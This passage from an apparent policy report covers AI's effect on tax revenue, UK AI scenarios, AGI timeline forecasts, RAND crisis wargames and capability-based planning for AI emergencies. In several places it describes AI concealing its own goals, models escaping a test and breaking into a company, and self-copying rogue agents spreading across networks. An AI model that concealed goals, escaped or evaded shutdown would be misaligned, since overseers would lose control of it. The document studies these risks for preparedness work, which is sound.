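| After labour's share falls to 50 per cent | Revenue left, as a share of income | Growth needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
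| Nothing else changes | 22.5 per cent | 6.7 per cent |
| The state can't tax any of the extra profit, because it goes abroad | 21 per cent | 14.3 per cent |
| The state spends 1 per cent of income on displaced workers | 21.5 per cent | 11.6 per cent |
| The state raises its tax on capital income from 15 to 18 per cent | 24 per cent | None |

Where the profits go could therefore matter more than the fall in wages, and that is a serious worry for countries without large AI companies. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues modelled six scenarios for an average OECD country, in which total tax revenue over ten years ranged from roughly unchanged to 15 per cent lower. After the cost of modest support for displaced workers was deducted, revenue was 28 per cent lower in the worst case. The researchers also point out that some gains from AI may reach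 people as free or cheaper services, which leaves no income to tax.

ITIF used a similar calculation to argue that the danger is remote. In its model of the United States, labour's share would have to fall from 57 to about 52 per cent in a single year before revenue dropped, and to about 21 per cent within ten years to keep revenue down. Yet the share has hardly moved in seven decades. The model exaggerates the loss by counting no additional tax on the extra profits. But it also understates the danger, because it tests only whether revenue falls in dollars. In a normal year, the model has revenue growing from $4.7 trillion to $4.9 trillion, or by about 4 per cent, which is roughly the American growth rate before subtracting inflation. Revenue that stays level in dollars buys less every year, so a government would be in trouble well before its dollar revenue fell.

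ITIF is right that speed matters. In the example above, if the economy grows by 2 per cent a year after inflation, revenue shrinks only if labour's share falls by more than about three percentage points in a year. If the ten-point fall takes a decade, revenue keeps rising but ends up 6.25 per cent lower than it would have been without the fall.

Whether growth solves the problem depends on spending. Dynan and colleagues estimate that faster productivity growth, with the gains spread evenly, would leave US federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after 30 years. But 30 of those points come from assuming that spending on pensions, defence and other programmes lags behind the growing economy. In practice, American governments have kept much of this spending fairly steady as a share of GDP. Even without AI, the British state faces pressure to spend a larger share of GDP. The OBR puts public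 spending at 40 per cent of GDP in 2030–31 and expects it to reach 49 per cent over the following 45 years, partly because the population is ageing.

The unit can now write a better question: if labour's share of income fell from 60 to 50 per cent within five years, which tax changes could raise another 1.5 per cent of national income within 18 months of a decision, and what would officials need to have ready? The chancellor would make the decision in Britain, while in the United States Congress would decide and the Treasury would prepare options. Evidence could change the answer, because tax records can show how much AI profit goes abroad. Others have done much of the economics, but Ieong and colleagues recommend no specific reforms because the right ones differ between countries. A national unit would still need to work out how long each reform would take.

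Choosing which tax to raise is harder than calculating the increase needed. In the example, raising the tax on labour from 30 to 33 per cent would close the gap just as effectively as raising the tax on capital from 15 to 18 per cent, but it would fall on workers whose share had just shrunk. ITIF objects that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI and research. Korinek and Lockwood partly agree, so they distinguish the ordinary return that investors need before they will invest from "rents", the profits above that level. The state could in theory tax rents heavily without discouraging investment, but rents are hard to separate from the reward for taking a risk, and tax officials would need years to work out a reliable method.

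Officials could make several preparations now without taxing anyone. They could draft rules for collecting sales tax or value-added tax on AI services that households buy, which Korinek and Lockwood think existing systems could handle. They could also begin work on measuring rents, and ask the statistics office to publish labour's share of income every quarter. By contrast, a public fund that owns shares in AI companies has to buy them before their value rises, so ministers would have to risk money while the evidence was still uncertain. The unit should tell them when they must decide.

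### Who chooses the questions

Under the draft mandate proposed earlier, the head of the unit chooses the questions after consulting ministers and parliament. This stops a minister from blocking an awkward subject, but it leaves the choice to people who already work in government.

Outside experts may choose just as narrowly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a meeting in the US Capitol at which about 80 people from government, national security, universities, industry and civil society discussed AGI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped organise and fund the meeting. The report lists six policy options, including tests of AI models, war games and closer work with allies, but nothing on wages, taxes or benefits. That is reasonable for a meeting about global risks, but a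 unit that took its whole programme from such meetings would miss most of what affects household budgets.

The economist Glenn Hubbard, who advised President George W. Bush, and Luke Pardue of the Aspen Economic Strategy Group make this criticism of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. In a commentary that Mint republished, they call its focus on threats a fine start but want workers to get as much attention. They argue that America's failure to help workers who lost factory jobs to trade with China caused a political backlash that continues today. That failure was partly one of design, because strict eligibility rules meant that few of these workers used the wage insurance the United States offered. Someone who had applied and been refused could have told officials which rules to change.

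General opinion polls give a unit much less to work with. In a Pew survey that Dynan and colleagues cite, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. This shows that people are worried, but not which decisions they want the government to prepare. A unit would learn more by inviting 40 randomly chosen residents to discuss its draft list over two weekends and letting them add one study a year. Caseworkers, teachers and tribunal judges could propose questions too. The panel would probably miss some questions, such as the formula for raising pensions, so its choices should add to the experts' choices rather than replace them.

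Widening the group does not remove every bias, because a list can be built on one view of AI before any study begins. All three published lists start from AGI or something more powerful. If AI advances more slowly than expected, the questions about decisive weapons and digital minds become less urgent, while those about tribunals and AI companions remain. Dynan and colleagues mention other possibilities that they did not model: public resistance might limit AI's effects, AI might reduce inequality by helping less-skilled workers most, or people might use their higher earnings to work less. A head can ask whether each study would still be useful in one of these worlds, and should make sure that some would be. Negele and colleagues ask one such question, which is how Europe could avoid wasting money if AGI does not arrive quickly.

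A question's wording can also contain an assumption, as in "How do we win the race to AGI?", which implies that being first is what matters. Participants in the Capitol meeting warned against describing competition with China as a simple race, because China puts more weight on spreading AI through its existing industries. Mitre adds that adopting a technology well has mattered more in military history than inventing it. A defence ministry would learn more by asking whether its forces would benefit more from a better model or from wider use of the models they have.

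A list of only dangers is also one-sided. If AI produced ten times as many promising medicines, the drug regulator's review might become the main reason patients waited for them. The health minister could hire more assessors, but training them takes years, so the unit should ask how many the regulator would need and when training would have to begin.

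## Building scenarios, using forecasts and running exercises

Once a unit has chosen a question, such as how many assessors the drug regulator would need if AI multiplied the number of promising medicines, it must decide how to study it. Scenarios can show where a plan would fail. Forecasts help with decisions about timing and spending, and an exercise can reveal that two departments each expect the other to act.

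### From six uncertainties to five scenarios

In 2023, the Government Office for Science first wrote scenarios for AI in 2030, with help from more than 70 experts. The team chose five critical uncertainties, which are factors that will strongly influence the future of AI but that nobody can predict well. It described two plausible extremes for each, which allowed 32 combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that made no sense. Experts voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13, and the team wrote those up as stories.

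For the June 2026 set, the office kept this framework but rewrote every scenario. It also made labour displacement an uncertainty of its own, because AI can spread widely without putting many people out of work. The six uncertainties are now:

- capability: how fast AI improves, and whether shortages of chips or data slow it down
- distribution: how many companies and countries make the best models, and who can use them
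- security: whether AI systems do what their operators intend, and how much harm criminals and hostile states can do with them
- adoption: how widely people use AI, and how much they let it do unsupervised
- labour displacement: whether AI mainly helps workers or replaces them
- global cooperation: whether countries agree on rules for AI or race each other

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. A score of 1 is the lowest outcome the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 on capability means much better AI than in 2026.

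| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, a fall in the value of AI companies holds back growth for a while, and employers give AI little freedom. In Open Frontier, AI is equally limited, but anyone can download models nearly as good as the best ones, which helps both small firms and criminals. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still check its work, new jobs appear and wages rise. In Transformation Economy, equally capable AI replaces much of the office workforce, and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off,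 AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks and conceals goals of its own, while the race between the United States and China keeps both from dealing with the danger.

The scores are rough judgements. The main text gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution, for example, while an annex gives it a 2.

### One policy in two futures

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score, so comparing them shows how much outcomes depend on what employers and governments do with the technology. One possible government response is a British wage-insurance scheme, funded by a payroll levy, that pays people who lose a job to AI half the difference between their old and new wages.

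In Augmented Growth the scheme works well. Unemployment is stable and most people who lose a job find another. If 100,000 people claim after an average pay cut of £4,000, the scheme costs £200 million a year. The levy brings in more each year as wages rise.

In Transformation Economy, only half of the people whom AI replaces find new work. If AI replaces a million people, and the 500,000 who find jobs earn £12,000 less than before, the scheme costs £3 billion a year while the levy raises less because payrolls have shrunk. The other 500,000 need help most, but they would get nothing even if the scheme had more money, because they have no new wage to compare with the old one.

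Ministers could fix the design by adding a benefit, funded from general taxation, for people who stay out of work. The scheme needs reliable records of people's past earnings in both futures, so officials could start on those records before anyone knows which future is coming.

The office calls this stress testing and recommends two other exercises. In one, called "backcasting", officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the other, they imagine a shock, such as the failure of safety checks that the government and AI companies had agreed on, and ask what it would do to their plans.

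Britain's health department has adapted the scenarios for its own planning. It assumed that AI would become advanced, kept only the three scenarios with the most capable AI, and extended them further into the future. It then asked clinicians, regulators, academics and others whether the scenarios were believable and what they would mean for patients and staff. This is a sensible way to make general scenarios useful to hospital planners. But without Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the department can't see which of its plans would waste money if progress slowed. The published account describes the method but names no policy that the department changed as a result.

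Some policies help in one future and do harm in another. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh gives the example of measures that strengthen the American position against China, such as export limits. They might give the United States more time to spend on safety if it is ahead, but they might also make an agreement with China less likely when both countries want one. Marsh was fully comfortable with only a few measures, including a joint congressional committee on AGI and a register of AI chips. But all of Marsh's scenarios assume that somebody builds AGI, so they can't show whether these measures would be worth having if nobody did.

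### Why the scenarios have no probabilities and no new British policy

The Government Office for Science gives no probabilities for its five scenarios because it thinks that neither more data nor calculation can resolve uncertainty this deep. Such probabilities would also mean little, because the world of 2030 will almost certainly not match any of the scenarios exactly. Six scores from 1 to 5 allow 15,625 combinations, and the office itself expects a mixture. A unit can instead estimate the probability of a single outcome that matters to a decision, such as British unemployment exceeding 8 per cent before the end of 2030.

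The scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new, since officials can't fairly test a policy in a story where ministers have already solved the problem. Other governments do act. In Take-Off, for example, the US government forms a partnership with the leading AI companies and decides who may use their best models, while unemployment in Britain rises above recession levels and the British government doesn't respond. Ministers should therefore read the worst outcomes as descriptions of what would happen to a passive country, and use them to test policies rather than to predict the future.

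The scenarios leave out an important combination, very capable AI with low adoption. Adoption is high in all three scenarios with more capable AI, though the office acknowledges that very capable AI might spread slowly if laws, costs or habits held it back. In 2026 only about one in four British firms used AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did, so a unit would have good reason to write this sixth scenario itself. In it, payroll tax revenue would hold up well, but AI-powered cyberattacks could still be as bad as in Take-Off, because attackers could use AI that British firms hadn't adopted.

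### How the 2023 scenarios have aged

The office named its 2023 scenarios AI Disappoints, AI Wild West, AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI on a Knife Edge and Unpredictable Advanced AI. AI Disappoints has matched events least well. The largest technology companies more than doubled their investment between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. The office has replaced the scenario with Slow Burn and now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, since companies could find new uses for existing systems even without radical improvements.

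The AI Wild West scenario, the forerunner of Open Frontier, looks more accurate. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that it had trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent. The office estimates that downloadable models match the best closed ones after around three months. The evidence on the AI Disrupts the Workforce scenario is still unclear. Hiring has slowed more in entry-level jobs and in jobs that AI could do, but the office found little robust evidence that AI was the cause.

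The biggest revision concerns safety, which scored 4 in AI on a Knife Edge and scores 1 in its successor, Take-Off. A few weeks after the office published the new scenarios, the public learned that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. The escape resembles the loss of control in Open Frontier.

The comparison shows how quickly scenarios become outdated. It doesn't show whether the 2023 set was right or wrong, because the office never predicted any of the five futures. The office wrote that set in 2023, published it only in April 2025, and replaced it 14 months later. A unit should plan to revise its scenarios every year and publish them soon after writing them.

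### When forecasters expect advanced AI

During 2026, many forecasters came to expect powerful AI much sooner. In November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in it thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development a great deal. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

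In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He had earlier put superintelligence most of a decade away, and he changed his forecast largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

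Older forecasts are very different. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. The review also cites Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts.

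| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | AGI, by a fairly easy test | About 2033 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
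| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) |

Part of this spread comes from the wording. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put the last two events 69 years apart, although a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job. Some of that gap may be the time employers need to adopt a technology. American factories took two to four decades to get the full benefit of electricity. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

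The agreement among the shorter forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears, because the forecasters follow the same news and read each other's work. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies also share social networks and incentives, so they may all make the same mistake. Forecasters also revise their dates in both directions. In late 2025 *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, and a year later his group moved its dates closer again, so a unit that had tied its plans to those dates would have had to revise them twice.

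### Using forecasts without choosing a date

A unit can work out how likely an event must be before a preparation is worth its cost, instead of choosing a date. A preparation that costs c and prevents a loss of L is worth its cost when the probability of the event is greater than c ÷ L.

Suppose drafting the law for a wage-insurance scheme costs 2 million. If mass layoffs came and no draft was ready, the scheme would open late and workers would lose 200 million. Drafting is worthwhile if the chance of mass layoffs in the next three years is above 1 per cent, so an adviser who puts it at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent should both support the draft. Hiring and training staff in advance would cost 60 million. If that prevented the same loss, the chance would have to be above 30 per cent to justify it, and the two advisers would disagree. The unit can recommend the draft at once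 and tell ministers what evidence would justify hiring. If either preparation prevented only half the loss, its threshold would double.

Sarma and colleagues similarly advise using forecasts to structure scenarios and prepare for a range of futures. They are most confident in the growth of computing power, the scale of investment, and the general shift in forecasts towards earlier dates. They have little confidence in any specific date or in forecasts of AI's economic effects.

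Their main reason is that nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly. AGI had not arrived when they wrote, so they could not check whose dates were right, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over to predicting AGI. In one tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on ordinary questions, still disagreed widely about AI's risks after months of structured discussion. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

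The measurements behind the forecasts are weak as well. Leading tests of AI often become too easy within two years. Most of the influential models of AI progress were each built by one team or person, and independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce them. Sarma and colleagues want governments and charities to pay for attempts to reproduce the models, for tests that companies can't train their models on, and for forecasts of intermediate milestones. They also want AI companies to measure how much of their research is now done by AI. That share is probably the best early sign of a sudden acceleration, and it is hard for outsiders to estimate.

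The RAND review also recommends agreeing in advance on signposts, which are observable events that should make officials revisit a plan. Two examples are AI completing weeks-long software projects without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first was already close in June 2026, when the Government Office for Science reported early signs of AI doing weeks-long tasks.

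But Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee. A signpost should therefore trigger a review with a deadline.

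Different policies need different signposts. Security officials have to act on what a model can do in tests, because a model that helps design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Labour ministries can wait for changes in jobs and pay before they spend heavily, as long as the means of paying people already exist. To track these changes, payroll data are more reliable than opinions. In a trial that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools took 19 per cent longer to finish their work but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are much better, but managers may still misjudge how AI affects their firms.

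### AI forecasters and a small team

A small unit no longer needs a large panel of people to forecast ordinary events. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before. In a separate comparison, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) found that ten professional forecasters led the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

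The single forecaster in a unit of twelve could therefore ask AI systems hundreds of questions every week, such as whether accountancy firms will hire fewer graduates next spring. The forecaster would spend most of their time wording the questions precisely, investigating surprising answers and recording the forecasts so that the unit can score them later.

These results do not show that AI can forecast the economy of 2035 any better than people can. Ten AI forecasters may also be built on the same few models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who think independently.

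AI can also help with the research itself. Language models drafted most of the text of the RAND review from the lead researcher's outlines, which let a small team cover a large literature quickly. But some drafts cited papers that did not exist, gave outdated facts or confused separate ideas, and each of the four authors checked every reference before publication. A unit that works this way needs to set aside time for the same checks.

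### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND runs two-hour exercises in which players face a crisis caused by advanced AI. Each crisis is also meant to be a signpost on the way to transformative AI, as Predd, Chessen and Smith explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025). By autumn 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player-hours, according to RAND's Girven. That is about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

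| Scenario | Crisis | Games | What players wanted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China announces a $200 billion plan to reach AGI within a year, and an American company says it already has | 6, reported October 2025 | A way to check technical claims and act quickly |
| Robot Insurgency | A huge cyberattack turns out to come from uncontrolled AI agents | 4, reported October 2025 | Fast identification of the attacker, backup systems and a plan |
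| Societal Warfare | China exploits American anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | 7, June 2025 to April 2026 | Clear roles for federal and state officials, and joint action with allies |
| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | AI disrupts jobs and the economy | 26, April 2025 to May 2026 | Better data on jobs, and emergency spending powers |

RAND has also reported on 26 games from five scenarios, played between June 2025 and February 2026. One of the five scenarios was Business and Civil Society, so some games may appear in both totals. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in another game, about AI and biology, wanted closer tracking of how dangerous capabilities spread and earlier warning of outbreaks.

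The economic games come closest to the question of falling wages and tax revenue. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* describes games that typically had 10 to 16 players from the United States, Europe and Asia. They included people who had worked in government, business and civil-society leaders, think-tank researchers and specialists in AI policy. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. They expected income tax revenue to fall just as demand for public spending rose. They also worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist governments. Nobody found a good way to handle competition with China, because faster adoption could cause unrest at home and the United States could lose its economic lead if it adopted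 AI more slowly.

The report recommends emergency spending powers, approved in advance, that take effect when job losses pass a threshold. This is compatible with the RAND review's warning about trip wires, because statisticians can count lost jobs and a government can stop a temporary payment if the threshold proves wrong. It is much harder to agree that an AI system has reached human level, or to undo a ban that followed automatically.

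In the Societal Warfare games, players thought hostile propaganda worked mainly because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* therefore recommends treating public trust as a matter of national security, partly by helping workers retrain.

### One game from start to finish

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a session of the Robot Insurgency game works. The organisers choose players for their careers and knowledge and do not ask them to prepare. Each player represents a member of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Players defend the interests of the post but need not imitate the person who holds it. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and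 chairs the meeting.

In the first turn, the players read intelligence reports and public news about a massive cyberattack. The government can't tell who is behind it. A specialist briefs the players and answers their questions, and they discuss what the attack means for the country. Their imaginary staffs have already drawn up several responses, and the committee has to recommend one to the president.

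Players who suspected China wanted a very different response from those who suspected terrorists or a runaway AI system, and the government could not have carried out both. The players concluded that identifying the attacker quickly was essential.

The second turn is set about a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched the attack and are spreading through computer networks around the world, for no known reason. They have to advise the president again. Many said the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible, so the useful work had to happen before the crisis. They wanted secure communications, backups for systems such as power and water, and a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines. They also wanted experts who could analyse a hostile AI system very quickly, but were unsure whether government could find such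 people outside the AI companies.

Notetakers record the discussion throughout. After several runs, the researchers compare the notes and look for recurring problems, things the players wished government could do, and plans they wished someone had written. For the economic games, an internal AI tool combined the notes and the researchers reviewed the result. This saves time, but a summary of common themes can easily omit a point that only one player noticed.

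A unit that copies the format should end the exercise with a half-hour debrief. Each player could independently write down who was in charge, which decision took longest and what information was missing. If the Treasury official and the welfare official disagree about who was in charge, the unit has found a problem that ministers could fix that week.

### How much the games prove

The games are cheap and easy to repeat, but they are weak evidence for particular policies. RAND chooses the players, and people who accept an invitation to a game about AGI probably take AGI more seriously than most officials do. Some Societal Warfare players were law students or RAND's own researchers, who may behave differently from people who have run a department. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who both fund work on the dangers of AI, helped fund the Robot Insurgency games, though RAND says donors have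 no influence over its findings.

The designers also choose the crisis. Players who start from mass job losses will naturally conclude that unemployment schemes are too small, but the game can't show how likely those losses are. Even the finding about attribution partly reflects the script, since the designers hid the attacker's identity until the second turn. Exercise Cygnus had a similar limitation, because it began after the imaginary virus had spread.

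Most of the resulting recommendations were familiar before the games. Independent testing of AI models, taxes suited to an AI economy and trials of a basic income all have many supporters in AI policy, and AI policy experts were among the players. Players' beliefs seem to have mattered a great deal. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises RAND ran in 2024, recommendations varied dramatically with how players defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Running another twenty games with similar players would make the recommendations look better supported without testing any of them.

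A government could test the game's value with a comparison group. It could take 26 groups of officials and have half play the game while the others spend the same two hours reading and discussing a written briefing. A month later, every group would face a new simulated crisis, and assessors who did not know which groups had played would record how long each took to agree on who should lead. If the groups that had played agreed no faster, the government could stop running the games.

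Surveys are a less demanding test. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge runs a strategy game about the race to build powerful AI. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* says that the game's evaluators survey players before and after, watch them play and ask the facilitators for their assessments. These methods can show that a game changed people's minds, but not that they made better decisions afterwards.

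Older research supports a narrower use of role-play, for predicting how opponents will behave. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting decisions in six conflicts. People who only thought about the conflicts were right 28 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent, and groups who acted out the roles 64 per cent. A unit might therefore learn more from a game about how Washington would react if Europe withheld chipmaking machines than from one about the best design for unemployment benefits. Green did not study whether officials who take part in role-play later make better decisions.

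Scenarios can make forecasts worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes experiments in which experts worked through detailed stories about possible futures. Afterwards, so many outcomes seemed likely to the experts that their probabilities for mutually exclusive events added up to more than 100 per cent. A unit can guard against this by asking its staff for their probabilities before they write scenarios, and checking afterwards that any new figures for mutually exclusive events do not total more than 100 per cent.

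## Turning scenarios into a list of what government must be able to do

Scenarios and games show where plans would fail, but ministers then have to decide what to prepare first. Governments usually rank dangers by how likely and how harmful they are, and prepare for those at the top. In capability-based planning, officials instead work out what the state would need to be able to do in each of many scenarios, and prepare whatever most of the scenarios, or the worst of them, require.

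### Why ranking works badly for AI

The British government ranks the risks facing the country in a classified assessment and publishes a version of it. The latest, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and lists 95 risks. Officials describe a "reasonable worst case" for each risk and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They judge the likelihood of malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, over the next two years, and the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over the next five, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

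An older edition of the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, was narrower. It applied the two-year limit to every risk and generally required evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. For attacks, officials could instead show that someone had the intent and the means, and that Britain was vulnerable. The probability threshold may have changed since.

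A short horizon is harmful when preparation is slow. Suppose a danger will emerge in three years, and the law, staff and secure laboratory needed to handle it take four years to set up. With a two-year horizon, the danger enters the assessment after one year, so the government is ready two years too late. With a five-year horizon, work can start now, but the government is still a year late.

The floor of 1 in 100,000 probably excludes few AI risks, because some forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe far higher. The demand for evidence is a bigger obstacle. The older method set aside any risk that officials lacked enough evidence to assess, and a new kind of AI accident has no past cases to provide that evidence.

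Experts can still estimate an event's probability, but they disagree too much for a ranking to mean anything. One expert might give an event a 0.1 per cent chance over five years, which puts it in the lowest of the register's five bands, while another gives it 10 per cent, which puts it in the second highest. Under the older method, officials used an event's place on the grid to help decide whether to write a specific plan for it or rely on general preparations.

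British officials avoid this problem by treating AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, and assessing it separately. The UK Government (2025) explained in its national resilience plan that chronic risks tend to call for changes in policy rather than an emergency response. When an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI, the minister Dan Jarvis answered that the technology department's AI risk register already included it (*Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, February 2026). But losing control of an AI system would be an emergency, as it was for the company that OpenAI's escaped models broke into.

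Ranking risks suits dangers with long records. In the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), Mfon Akpan of the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, praised the government's work on flooding but said it struggled with novel risks. Akpan also said that a single reasonable worst case doesn't cover everything that could go wrong. In 2021, another Lords committee urged ministers to rely less on forecasting separate risks and more on general preparedness, according to PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), a member of that committee called the system "completely deficient" at planning for long-term risks.

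### From scenarios to ratings

In August 2026 Isaak Mengesha of Oxford and four colleagues applied capability-based planning to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-powered cyberattacks.

For each class, the researchers picked three yes-or-no questions, or "axes", and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. One scenario might be an intelligence service whose officers approve each attack by a secret model. The scenario with the opposite answers might be thousands of freely available maintenance agents that jam hospital networks by repeating the same mistake.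 Where several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the more severe one.

This forces planners to consider cases they would not otherwise have thought of, but the cases differ only along the axes they chose. None of the axes covers how much warning the government gets or whether the computers are on its own territory. A British unit would want to add the location of the computers, since most of the leading AI companies are American.

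In this method, a government capability is a function applied to a target. For example, applying the function "contain" to the target "computing power" gives the ability to cut off computing power. There are eleven targets, including models and infrastructure, and 65 capabilities in total.

Raters then take each pair of a capability and a scenario and answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, they leave the rest blank.
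- Deployable (D): could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because nothing can replace it?

They also give two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) ranges from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Side effects (X) range from money and effort alone to harm that lasts for years or falls on people the crisis hardly threatened. Each scenario has a severity score (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's survival.

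The ratings depend on when the government acts, so raters divide each scenario into moments. Suppose a model copies itself onto rented servers on Monday, its developer notices on Wednesday, and by Friday there are copies in three more countries. The capability being rated is ordering cloud companies to suspend the accounts. On Monday the order is already needed, but nobody in government knows. On Wednesday ministers know, would agree to act, and can still reach the servers, so raters judge effectiveness, necessity and side effects as of Wednesday. For deployability they use the last moment before the order loses its value. If an unprepared government would need a week to draft the order and find the right companies, it would miss that moment, so it has to prepare the order in advance.

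Eleanor Parker of the UK Resilience Academy, which trains emergency planners, described similar reasoning to the House of Lords National Resilience Committee. She said planners should work out a danger's consequences, then what people would need, and only then the capabilities that would meet those needs. Britain's pandemic planners might have noticed the lack of mass testing if they had reasoned this way.

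### How the decision rules differ

Ministers want different things, so the ratings alone aren't enough to decide what to buy. Mengesha and colleagues therefore wrote several decision rules. A capability's score under each rule is the share of scenarios that meet the rule's conditions.

| Rule | A scenario counts if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | The capability helps without severe side effects |
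| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | It changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | It helps and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | It helps and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | It helps, nothing can replace it, and humanity's survival is at stake |

The next table applies two of these rules to invented ratings for three capabilities.

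| Capability | Runaway AI agents (S = 3) | Cyberattack on hospitals (S = 1) | Engineered virus (S = 2) | No-regret | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble a crisis team with AI companies | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Shut down data centres | N = 1, E = 3, X = 3 | N = 0, E = 1, X = 3 | Not applicable | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Run public services on backup systems | N = 0, E = 2, X = 1 | N = 1, E = 3, X = 1 | Not applicable | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

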